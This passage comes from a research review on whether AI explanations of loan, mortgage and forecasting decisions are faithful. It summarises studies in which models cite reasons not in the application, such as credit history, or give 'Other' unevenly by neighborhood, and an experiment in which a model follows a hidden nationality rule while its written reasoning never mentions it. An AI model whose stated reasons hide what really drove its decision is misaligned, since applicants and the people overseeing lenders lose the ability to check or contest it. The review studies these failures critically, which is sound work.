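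A more basic limit is that the models answered questions about features in general and never explained a particular decision. A model might wrongly describe how it usually treats debt and still correctly report that debts of 41 percent counted against the applicant in 00417. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a chain of thought written for that applicant would be faithful.

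On the license data, Llama and Qwen ranked cases slightly worse than random guessing would, and a lender would be unlikely to use a model that performed this poorly.

A companion study of loans, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), gives a clearer example of a mismatch. It asked three models how a borrower's debt ratio affects the chance of repayment, and all three answered that a higher ratio lowers it. The SHAP values for Llama and Qwen were consistent with that answer, but Gemma's suggested that very high ratios raised its estimate of the chance of repayment. A lender that repeated Gemma's answer to an applicant with heavy debts could be citing a factor that had helped the application.

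Both papers also compare the language models with LightGBM, a conventional method that learns from past loans. In the study of three datasets, a language model and LightGBM agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 55 to 60 percent of the time on average. Such low agreement is a reason to doubt the models' judgment, but it isn't evidence of unfaithful explanations, because an explanation can accurately describe an unusual way of weighing facts.

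### Turning the numbers into sentences

A lender could use a conventional model to make the decision, SHAP or a similar method to measure each fact's effect, and a language model to turn the numbers into prose. This would avoid relying on the deciding model to explain itself. Pratama and Tseng (2026) built such a system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, using a public set of 32,581 loan applications. They gave Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, the four most influential facts about an applicant and indicated whether each had raised or lowered the risk.

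In the audited case, Phi-2 reversed the effect of three of the four facts, saying they raised the estimated risk when they had lowered it. One case with a small, old model shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often.

Pratama and Tseng link the failure to unstable attributions. Across applicants, income raised the risk about as often as it lowered it. But any model that favors high incomes should produce this pattern, since SHAP compares each applicant with a typical one, and about half of applicants earn less than the typical applicant. Phi-2's prompt also included the direction of income's effect for this applicant, so variation between applicants can't explain why Phi-2 wrote the opposite.

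The comparison of SHAP with LIME, another attribution method, is more relevant to audits in general. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but agreed only loosely on the order. If a study judges a model's explanations against SHAP, some of SHAP's own errors will affect the results.

### The same mortgage application in two neighborhoods

Auditors can test a model without attributions by changing an application and rerunning the model. Agarwal and colleagues did this with mortgage applications that US lenders had refused in 2023. For each application from a neighborhood where most residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30 percent were Asian, they made a second version set in a mostly White neighborhood with a similar average income in the same metropolitan area. They kept the applicant's income, loan amount, debt ratio and loan-to-value ratio the same.

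This produced 8,373 pairs from five states. Four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters judged both versions under four different prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. Each model had to approve or deny the application and, for a denial, choose from nine standard reasons.

With the basic prompt, three of the four models refused the minority-neighborhood version more often. The gap averaged 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of Llama trained for finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York. Mistral-7B, the fourth model, had an average gap of 0.6 points.

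But Mistral gave different reasons for the two versions. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighborhood in New York, it listed an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the version in a White neighborhood. It chose "Other" for 51.3 percent of the originals and 7.7 percent of the White-neighborhood versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other," and giving it as a reason is hard to reconcile with a lender's legal duty to be specific.

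Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. The finance-trained Llama cited credit history in many refusals, although the prompt contained no information about it. Among applications it refused in both versions, it cited credit history in 52.6 percent of refusals for Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 45.9 percent of those for the matching White neighborhoods. A loan officer could have caught this error by reading the application, but would have needed both versions to see that the neighborhood made it more common.

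None of the nine reasons on the form mentions the neighborhood, so a model whose decision depended on it could report this only by choosing "Other." The limited options may explain part of the mismatch.

#### Instructions not to discriminate

Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding one of three instructions, which told the model to make fair decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to ignore the neighborhood, or to act as a fair-lending examiner.

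An instruction to ignore the neighborhood reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's slightly, from 4.1 to 4.6. Asking Qwen to be fair raised its gap to 6.8 points. Having the models play an examiner raised the gap for both Llama models and increased Mistral's from 0.6 to 1.8.

The instructions also changed the stated reasons. After the request for fairness, Qwen gave fewer reasons for the minority-neighborhood version than for the White one, reversing its earlier pattern, but chose "Other" more often. Llama-3.1-8B cited credit history about equally for both versions under the basic prompt, but more often for minority neighborhoods under all three instructions. A lender that added such an instruction and checked only approval rates could miss these changes.

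#### How far the mortgage results reach

In this audit, the model picks its reasons from a list of codes after the decision instead of writing step-by-step text. The results show that an irrelevant detail can change the reasons a model gives, but they don't show whether a chain of thought would have mentioned the neighborhood.

The prompt also stated the percentage of minority residents. A postcode is a weaker signal, because a model would have to know something about the area to react to it. The applications didn't include credit scores or savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighborhood than they would with a full application. The researchers also used a chat format that most of these models weren't trained on, which could have weakened their response to the added instructions.

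Differences in task and model size may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding by Mayne and colleagues that explanations were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age changed. That study tested predictions of income, and some of its models were much larger. If race rarely changed those predictions, explanations that omitted it would rarely mislead anyone. In the mortgage audit, the neighborhood changed many of the Llama models' decisions, so explanations that omitted it could mislead more often.

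### A loan model trained to favor one nationality

An auditor usually has to work out what drove a model's decisions. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary write-up published online, avoids this problem by training a model to follow a known rule. The researchers invented applicants for $5,000 loans, each with an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. They labeled every Canadian "approve" and every American "reject." They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on these applicants, having it write its reasoning before each decision. They rewarded correct decisions and formatting, regardless of what the reasoning said.

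After training, the model followed the rule in about 99.5 percent of 2,000 new cases. Its reasoning contained the word "Canadian" or "American" 43.9 percent of the time, almost the same as before training, but never gave nationality as a reason. These words appeared mostly in opening summaries of the application.

The researchers gave the model two loan applications from a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, identical except for nationality. When the applicant was Canadian, the model described the deficit as a minor concern and the loan as small compared with his income. When he was American, it said the same deficit suggested financial strain and the same loan was a significant portion of his income. Both arguments are plausible, and a loan officer who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the model was following a rule about nationality.

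The decisions still causally depended on the reasoning. The researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and kept the original reasoning. About 85 percent of the decisions stayed the same, so the model mostly followed its reasoning rather than the application. But the reasoning was neither complete nor sound, because it left out the only factor in the rule and cited others instead.

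A reader of the write-up objected that the model may have made its decision at the start and then used its own text as a record of it. The researcher agreed that this was plausible and repeated the test, letting the model add to the old reasoning before deciding. The share of unchanged decisions fell to 75 percent. The extra reasoning therefore let the model return to its rule in some cases, but it still usually followed the old reasoning.

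The researchers also trained the model on rules about gender, age, education, occupation, and whether income exceeded expenses, and it learned nearly all of them. Training on a gender rule raised the share of responses that mentioned gender from about 75 to 98 percent, but the model seldom used gender in its reasoning to justify the decision.

The exception was net income, which the reasoning often cited, though not always accurately. Under a rule that approved only people who spent more than they earned, the model described a surplus of $90 as too small to support a loan and a deficit of $940 as insignificant. GPT-4o mini, the judge, evaluated each response separately, so it couldn't detect the contradiction and counted such text as using net income. The study may therefore overstate how often the reasoning reported the rule.

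One possible reason the model doesn't mention nationality is that training can only strengthen what a model already does. If the model never cites nationality before training, text that cites it can't earn a reward. Mentions of an attribute as a reason tended to become more frequent with training if they had accompanied correct decisions beforehand, and less frequent if they had accompanied wrong ones, but the changes were small.

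A lender would probably never train a model on such a crude rule, though its officers' past decisions could reflect a weaker one. The experiment tested only one chat model, and earlier training may have discouraged that model from discussing nationality as a reason. The rules were also simple enough to follow without any reasoning. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary loan models hide a factor.

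### The same decision explained to different people

A model that decides fairly might still give some people better explanations than others. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet. Of the 80 scenarios used, 20 were about credit and the rest were about hiring, medicine and law. Each had two versions that differed in a demographic signal such as the person's name.

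Veldanda measured features of each explanation, such as its length, tone, hedging and reading level, and reported significant disparities on all eight measures. But the test checked only whether the two explanations differed in either direction. Almost any change to a prompt will change the wording of the answer, so two names from the same group would probably have produced significant differences too, but the study did not make that comparison.

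A more useful analysis looked at the direction of the differences between groups. Only 4 of the 25 reported differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and contained more distinct points. Explanations for Muslims contained fewer distinct points than those for Christians and had a higher reading level. Explanations did not differ significantly by race. Nobody rated the explanations, so it is unclear whether the longer ones were more helpful.

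The prompts also stated the decision, and the models only had to justify it. Since the models didn't decide to refuse anyone, their explanations can't be faithful or unfaithful to their own reasons for refusing. The study is more relevant to a lender that uses one system to decide and a language model to write the letters. Such a lender should check whether some applicants got vaguer letters than others with the same credit problems.

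### Forecasts of outcomes the model may remember

A model that forecasts a share price from old news may have learned the later price in training. This problem mostly does not arise in decisions about private borrowers.

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose as much as 318 percent. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, July 29. They asked whether the share price rose or fell, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it didn't recall. It gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Any analysis of the loan by this model might therefore have started from knowing that the shares rose.

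Gao and colleagues measured recall as the combined probability of "up" and "down," which is near 1 when the model commits to a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown." They then tested whether the model's forecasts from news headlines were more accurate where recall was stronger, using the equation

*Y* = *a* + *bf* + *cL* + *d*(*f* × *L*).

Here *Y* is the next day's return, *f* the forecast and *L* the recall score. A positive *d* means that the forecasts work better for outcomes the model seems to have memorized. A forecast one step more favorable went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect grew by 0.067 points, or about a third, when the recall score was one standard deviation higher. Forecasts of companies' investment spending from earnings calls showed a similar but weaker pattern.

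Recall fell to almost nothing for dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023, which supports the idea that the score measures memory. The link between recall and accuracy also disappeared, but this was likely in any case because recall was near zero for most companies and so varied little.

Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably stop it from using them. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5 percent in various quarters, and told it to use no information from after 2010. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters through 2010, 98.0 percent for later quarters covered by its training data, and 40 percent for quarters after that data ended. A lower score under the instruction would have been only weak evidence that the instruction worked, because a model that has memorized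 the answer can still imitate a forecaster who doesn't know it.

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco paper, found a similar contrast for inflation. ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past inflation were about as accurate as standard benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were mostly inaccurate and out of date.

#### Recalled facts in the written reasoning

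These tests measure the accuracy of forecasts. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked at the written reasons. They split each one into separate claims and checked whether anyone could have known each claim on the date of the forecast. They then reran the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate each claim's Shapley value. The leaked share is

Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|,

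where ℓᵢ is 1 for a claim that wasn't yet knowable and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast from December 2019 rests on three claims with Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the first refers to lockdowns in 2020. The leaked share is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60 percent.

The researchers had Qwen3.5-35B rank groups of five US stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's rankings and the actual ones, converted from the published scores. Random rankings would average 0, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

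| Method | Leaked share | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier information | 26.0% | 0.41 |
| Instruction, then self-review | 10.3% | 0.20 |
| Web search limited by date | 73.3% | 0.45 |
| Limited search, with each claim checked | 12.2% | 0.23 |

Accuracy roughly halved when the model checked its reasoning for leaks of later information, which suggests that much of its apparent skill came from hindsight. Date filters don't reliably keep such information out of search results, because pages with early dates can contain later edits.

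The leaked share counts only what the model writes down. If Qwen's forecast drew on training data about the collapse of a cruise line's shares, but its written reasoning mentioned only the company's debts in 2019, the leaked share would be zero. A low leaked share therefore doesn't show that the model made its forecast without hindsight.

#### Hiding names and dates

Another approach is to remove anything that would let the model recognize the case. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, built a trading test from Chinese share prices alone, without news or accounts. When a model could see the ticker of one large company, it recommended buying more and described the company as a defensive blue chip, but it declined to trade in all 25 tests when the researchers hid the ticker and kept the same numbers.

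The reason the model gave may have been faithful, since the company's reputation seems to have driven the trade. But the reputation came from the model's training, not from the data it was supposed to analyze. When names and dates were hidden, its reasons referred instead to how the anonymous stocks ranked on price-based measures. Zhu and colleagues report this change in connection with ten leading models, but they compared hidden and visible names in only one model, Step-3.5-Flash. The ten-model comparison used only hidden names.

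Hiding the names worked well for price data. When ten models tried to identify stocks from the disguised records, none was right on its first guess more than 3 percent of the time. Text is much harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o an earnings call from the furniture company Ethan Allen with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model identified the company, quarter and year. It also recognized every disguised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

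Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, found the same problem in news about large US companies. Given four companies from the same industry, commercial models identified which one the disguised news was about 62 to 74 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 28 percent. These were decision models, which return probabilities without explanations, so the study tests how well disguises work but not stated reasoning.

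In their earnings study, Kim and colleagues removed names and years from the accounts, but the remaining figures might have identified some companies. Their test on later earnings is better evidence that the model was not recalling the results.

#### Waiting for new data

Testing a model on later data rules out recall of the outcomes only if its training ended before the events. Dehkordi and colleagues kept the outcomes for January to July 2026 sealed until they had fixed their methods. They had trained a model on earlier news, and its forecasts had a daily correlation of 0.065 with price moves in late 2025. On the sealed data, the correlation fell to 0.020, which could be due to chance.

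The drop could have happened even if the model had not memorized the earlier outcomes, because a signal that looks good while researchers are choosing among methods often fades on new data. All the models they tested came out after July 2026, so the training data may include even the sealed period. The team has registered a further test on news from October 22, 2026 onward but has not yet run it.

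### No test yet of a large model in real lending

None of these credit audits tested a large current model that makes a lender's decisions. The models that assessed loans, mortgages and bankruptcies had at most 9 billion parameters. Veldanda tested larger models but gave them the decision in the prompt. Only the nationality experiment examined reasoning that a model wrote before deciding on a loan, and it used invented applicants.

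It is hard to predict how the results would change with a larger model or at a real lender. A larger model might give less weight to an applicant's neighborhood, or it might give the neighborhood the same weight and write a more convincing paragraph about debts. A real lender would supply a full credit file and might have an officer review each refusal. Agarwal and colleagues note that they did not test whether an officer's review would catch the disparities they found or make them worse.

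## Whether explanations help the people who read them

A lender relies on people to notice wrong decisions when it has an officer review refusals or invites applicants to contest them. Explanations are supposed to help with this, and some experiments test it by checking whether people who read an explanation accept correct decisions and reject wrong ones. Readers can do badly at this even when the explanation is faithful.

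### Five credit decisions, four kinds of explanation

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published such an experiment in February 2025. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications and the outcome of each. Participants imagined being the applicant and decided whether to accept or challenge the outcome. They knew an algorithm had helped the lender and could make mistakes, and they earned money for each correct judgment.

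Two of the five decisions, an approval and a refusal, were correct. The other three were wrong refusals. In one, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, the algorithm used only debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the last, it took no account of relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, assigned at random:

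- A plain list of the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. It didn't show which items the algorithm had used.
- The factors the algorithm had used, with the importance of each and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- The same factors, with averages and sources added.
- All of that plus the exact rule. One rule in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) accepts applicants who have had no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months.

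The table shows the percentage of participants who judged correctly with the plain list, and the change in percentage points with each of the other explanations. The last row shows how many felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

| Decision | Plain list | Factors used | Factors, averages and sources | Same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
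| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confidence | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked made worse judgments overall but felt more confident. They were also 12 to 16 points more likely to say they had enough information.

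People who read the plain list accepted the correct refusal as often as anyone else, so the list didn't simply make them suspicious of every refusal. But that refusal was easy to judge, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96 percent of the available credit.

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that errors are harder to spot when there is more to read. This fits the results for the refusal based on wrong data, which people caught slightly more often with the second and third explanations, whose tables had fewer rows than the plain list. The second hypothesis is that describing the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether the algorithm followed that logic rather than whether the logic makes sense. The last two explanations differ only in whether they include the rule. Adding it cut correct challenges from 71 to 59 percent for the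 refusal based on one factor and from 36 to 31 percent for the refusal that ignored relevant facts. The researchers caution that they didn't design the experiment to identify the mechanism.

The plain list may also have helped more directly, by giving readers more reason to ask whether the algorithm had ignored the applicant's income. Everyone could see the income in the profile, but the plain list set it beside an average of £43,166 and included a warning that the algorithm doesn't always consider everything on the list. The other explanations left out any fact the algorithm hadn't used.

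Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. The researchers used their own simplified predictions of who would miss a payment to classify the last two refusals as wrong, but a real lender might reasonably refuse a high earner with a debt collection account.

The algorithm was a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no tests), not a language model. The researchers knew how it worked and described it accurately, so unfaithful explanations can't have caused the harm. A faithful letter could mislead the applicant in 00417 in the same way. If it said that the lender declines anyone with two missed payments in a year, the applicant might confirm that they missed two payments and give up, without asking whether the lender should have considered the ten years of on-time payments before that.

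### Errors planted in the reasoning

A chain of thought also gives reasons for its verdict, which could make its errors harder to see. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people each read one chain of thought about an everyday moral situation, presented as a picture and a short text. Each chain ended with a verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. The researchers planted one error in some of the chains and left the rest intact. They asked readers whether the reasoning contained an error, and then how much they trusted the system on a scale from 1 to 7.

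| Planted error | Readers who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as readers of intact chains did (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23). Those who noticed an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "obvious," reduced the share of readers who reported an error from 47.0 to 40.5 percent but didn't change their trust. The effect on reporting was strongest for missing steps. Both percentages appear to include readers of intact chains, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

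Missing steps are the closest match to an explanation that leaves out a postcode's effect on a loan prediction. The 39.4 percent figure is probably too optimistic for that case, because the question told readers to look for errors and they could compare the reasoning with the picture and text. A loan application doesn't show whether the postcode affected the prediction.

A model had the same weakness in repeated checks, finding every contradiction but only 28.4 percent of missing steps. When a prompt asked specifically about missing steps, the model found 90 percent of them but also reported an error in half of the intact chains. A lender that screened its explanations this way would have to investigate many sound explanations.

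### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people notice wrong answers, which is different from noticing flaws in the reasoning. They used science and math problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high school graduates, who could follow the subject but would rarely be able to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

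| What readers saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing readers the full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it neither helped nor hurt readers' ability to catch errors. Their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct is stronger than these figures support. Readers judged wrong answers best when they saw arguments for and against, but the improvement over seeing the answer alone was about 7 judgments in 100, which could easily be due to chance.

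*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found clearer harm. In its experiment, explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. When the model was right, people who saw an explanation but no sources answered correctly 78.2 percent of the time, more often than without an explanation. When the model was wrong, they answered correctly 17.2 percent of the time, less often than without one. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

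The best result for explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that six of those answers were correct. People who saw only the answers got 48.5 percent of the questions right. Those who also read the model's explanations got 72.5 percent right, better than the model's own 60 percent. When the model was wrong, readers of its explanations found the right answer 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for people without them. Explanations written by human experts helped much less, and their readers got 55.5 percent of the questions right overall.

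Each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from the model's errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Separate comparisons between the groups support the gain in accuracy.

The benefit didn't extend to visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve puzzles in three stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the model's answer. When they then saw an explanation, accuracy was little changed at 48.8 percent, but their confidence rose for the first time.

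The results may differ because some readers could check what they read more easily than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their readers couldn't verify. In the FCA experiment, people were best at spotting incorrect data, which they could compare with the applicant's profile. If this is right, explanations should help a loan officer catch a miscopied debt ratio, but not the influence of a postcode that the explanation doesn't mention.

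### Explanations that readers like

Lenders often ask customers or staff whether an explanation was useful, but the answers can be misleading. Palod and colleagues asked readers whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. Readers said yes for 83.0 percent of the arguments that a different model had written afterward to support the answer, compared with 56.5 percent of the full reasoning texts.

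Readers can prefer a clearer presentation without judging answers more accurately. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) divides a model's reasoning into labeled steps that readers can check one at a time, and links each step to the earlier ones it used. The test involved 80 people and four grade-school math problems, two of which the model had answered wrongly. Readers rated this version easier to use and more useful than an ordinary chain of thought. They correctly judged 62 percent of the answers, compared with 68 percent for readers of the ordinary version, a difference that could be due to chance. The published group sizes imply that 24 of the 37 people with labeled steps caught neither mistake, compared with 19 of the 43 others. The labeled version was about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have canceled out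 its benefits.

None of these experiments recruited loan officers. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) did involve three mortgage professionals, each with at least 14 years of experience. They read summaries of loan files and chose between two explanations of each case, one from a small Qwen model and one from a version of that model with further training. Members of the public rated explanations written for applicants. Both exercises measured which explanations people preferred, not whether anyone could use them to catch a wrong decision. Lending experience might help officers notice a weak argument, but these results can't show whether it does.

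Readers may also misunderstand how a model uses its own text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from the reasoning of two models and recorded which deletions changed a particular later sentence. They then asked 80 people with college degrees to pick which of four sentences had influenced the later one. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

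In one example, a math problem said that a man runs 60-meter sprints, and the model later wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model began by considering what to find first. A reader would probably choose the sentence that gave the distance. The test is demanding because a deletion can change what the model writes next without changing its final answer. It shows that people can't predict how a model's text will continue after an edit, which is a weaker finding than that they misjudge what drove the answer.

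### A true reason that leaves the applicant refused again

An applicant may care less about judging the decision than about getting approved next time. Suppose the lender declines anyone with a debt ratio above 40 percent and, separately, anyone with two missed payments in the past year. The applicant in 00417 breaks both rules, but the letter mentions only the debts. The applicant pays down debts until they take 30 percent of income, applies again, and is refused because of the missed payments. The reason in the letter was true, but acting on it was not enough to get the loan. An applicant who knew both reasons could also have waited to reapply until the missed payments were more than a year old.

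Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. Let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the separate reasons for a refusal, each a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal on its own. Let Δ be the facts that the explanation cites and the rules of the test allow to change. The explanation is valid exactly when

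Δ ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*,

which means that it cites at least one fact from every reason. In the loan example, *R*₁ contains only the debt ratio and *R*₂ only the missed payments, so citing the debt ratio alone fails.

One reason can be enough if the reasons overlap. Suppose a lender declines people with heavy debts and low incomes under one rule, and people with heavy debts and missed payments under another. Someone who cuts their debts then no longer falls under either rule.

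The study covered seven sets of rules. Four control access to computer systems, and three determine eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Fixed rules determined each decision, and a language model only explained it. The study scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. A second model extracted the facts that each explanation cited. In a sample of 200, the verdicts based on its extractions matched those based on a human reader's 95 percent of the time.

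One family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal, but Gemma-4-12B's explanation included only the assets. The family could bring its assets under the limit and still be refused again because it owned a home.

Of the explanations given for refusals with more than one reason, 17,859 stated at least one true reason in full. In 37 percent of these, the person would still have been refused no matter how they changed the facts cited. For Gemma-3-12B, the share was 79 percent.

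Three models judged whether the stated reasons were true. They rated 84 to 89 percent of explanations as correct or nearly correct, and their ratings were little better than guessing at separating valid explanations from invalid ones. When asked whether acting on an explanation would work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A weaker judge scored 0.67.

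#### Stronger models and longer lists

Stronger models did much better, as did most weaker models when the prompt told them to name every rule behind the refusal. The table gives the percentage of valid explanations for refusals with more than one reason.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked for every reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 84 |
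| GPT-6 Luna | 92 | 97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 99 |

With the ordinary prompt, the five commercial models gave valid responses in 92 to 99 percent of cases, but their average fell to 84 percent when a refusal had four or more reasons. Four open-weight models gave valid responses in 40 to 77 percent of cases, which rose to 89 to 99 percent when they were allowed to reason at length first. Their rates dropped by a similar amount when there were many reasons.

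When asked for every reason, the small models wrote longer explanations, and most also cited more facts unrelated to the refusal.

A valid explanation may still not contain usable advice, because an explanation counts as valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even a change it never suggests. Arunkumar V therefore also tested the advice as written. When 13 of the models addressed their explanations to the person refused, following the advice exactly led to approval in only 8 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the model.

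The study didn't test lending, so the 37 percent figure can't be applied to loan refusals. Its rules often allow a single fact to disqualify someone, whereas many credit models add up factors. But Arunkumar V points out that a lender could follow the official advice that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and still leave out a reason that is enough for a refusal.

Under a points system, an applicant can also fix the problem truthfully given as the reason for a rejection and still not pass. On the traditional scorecard described earlier, the applicant in 00417 had 63 points and needed 110. Raising the points for debt ratio to the average among people who just passed would add only 9. Doing the same for missed payments as well would bring the total to 90, and the remaining 20 points are the shortfall for the postcode.

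## Attempts to make stated reasoning more faithful, and ways to avoid depending on it

Researchers have tried to make a model's stated reasons match its decisions more closely, either by changing how the model works through a question or by training it differently. A lender can also avoid the problem by having a conventional scoring model make the decision and using the language model only to word the letter explaining it.

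### Splitting the question into parts

If a model answers one part of a question without seeing the rest, the rest can't influence that answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called factored decomposition. The model breaks the question into smaller ones and answers each in a fresh conversation that contains only that smaller question. It then receives the original question with the smaller questions and their answers, and gives a final answer. For the applicant in 00417, one smaller question might be "How much do two missed payments in a year raise the risk of default?" The model doesn't see the postcode when it answers this question, so the postcode can't affect that answer.

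The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes and answers the small questions in a single conversation. They tested an early Claude model on 1,200 questions from four sets.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Small questions, one conversation | Small questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
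| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to planted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading cue | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

When the small questions were asked in separate conversations, the final answer depended more on the written steps, and misleading cues did much less harm. But this method lost two-thirds of the accuracy that a chain of thought had added to the model's baseline of 79.7 percent, its score when the prompt contained examples without any reasoning. Asking the small questions in a single conversation barely reduced accuracy, but cues then did more harm than with an ordinary chain of thought. The question-and-answer format alone doesn't protect against cues, so the protection seems to come from hiding the original question.

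The protection is also partial, because the model has the whole application as input both when it generates the small questions and when it combines the answers. It could generate a question about missed payments only when the applicant lives in 00417, and each answer would still look neutral.

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) retested the method on three recent open-weight models, using 100 questions that invite social stereotypes. They measured how much changing each fact altered the answer and how often the explanation credited that fact, then calculated the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model credits facts in proportion to their influence. Splitting the questions raised the correlation in all three models, from 0.78 to 0.83, from 0.73 to 0.78 and from 0.62 to 0.72. The uncertainty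 ranges overlap heavily, so the method may do little for current models on such questions.

### Running the reasoning as code

A chain of thought can end in an answer that doesn't follow from it. In one math problem about selling Lego sets, a model's steps ended at $200, but it answered 0. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prevented this by having the model write its reasoning as a program, with comments in plain English. Ordinary software then ran the program to get the answer.

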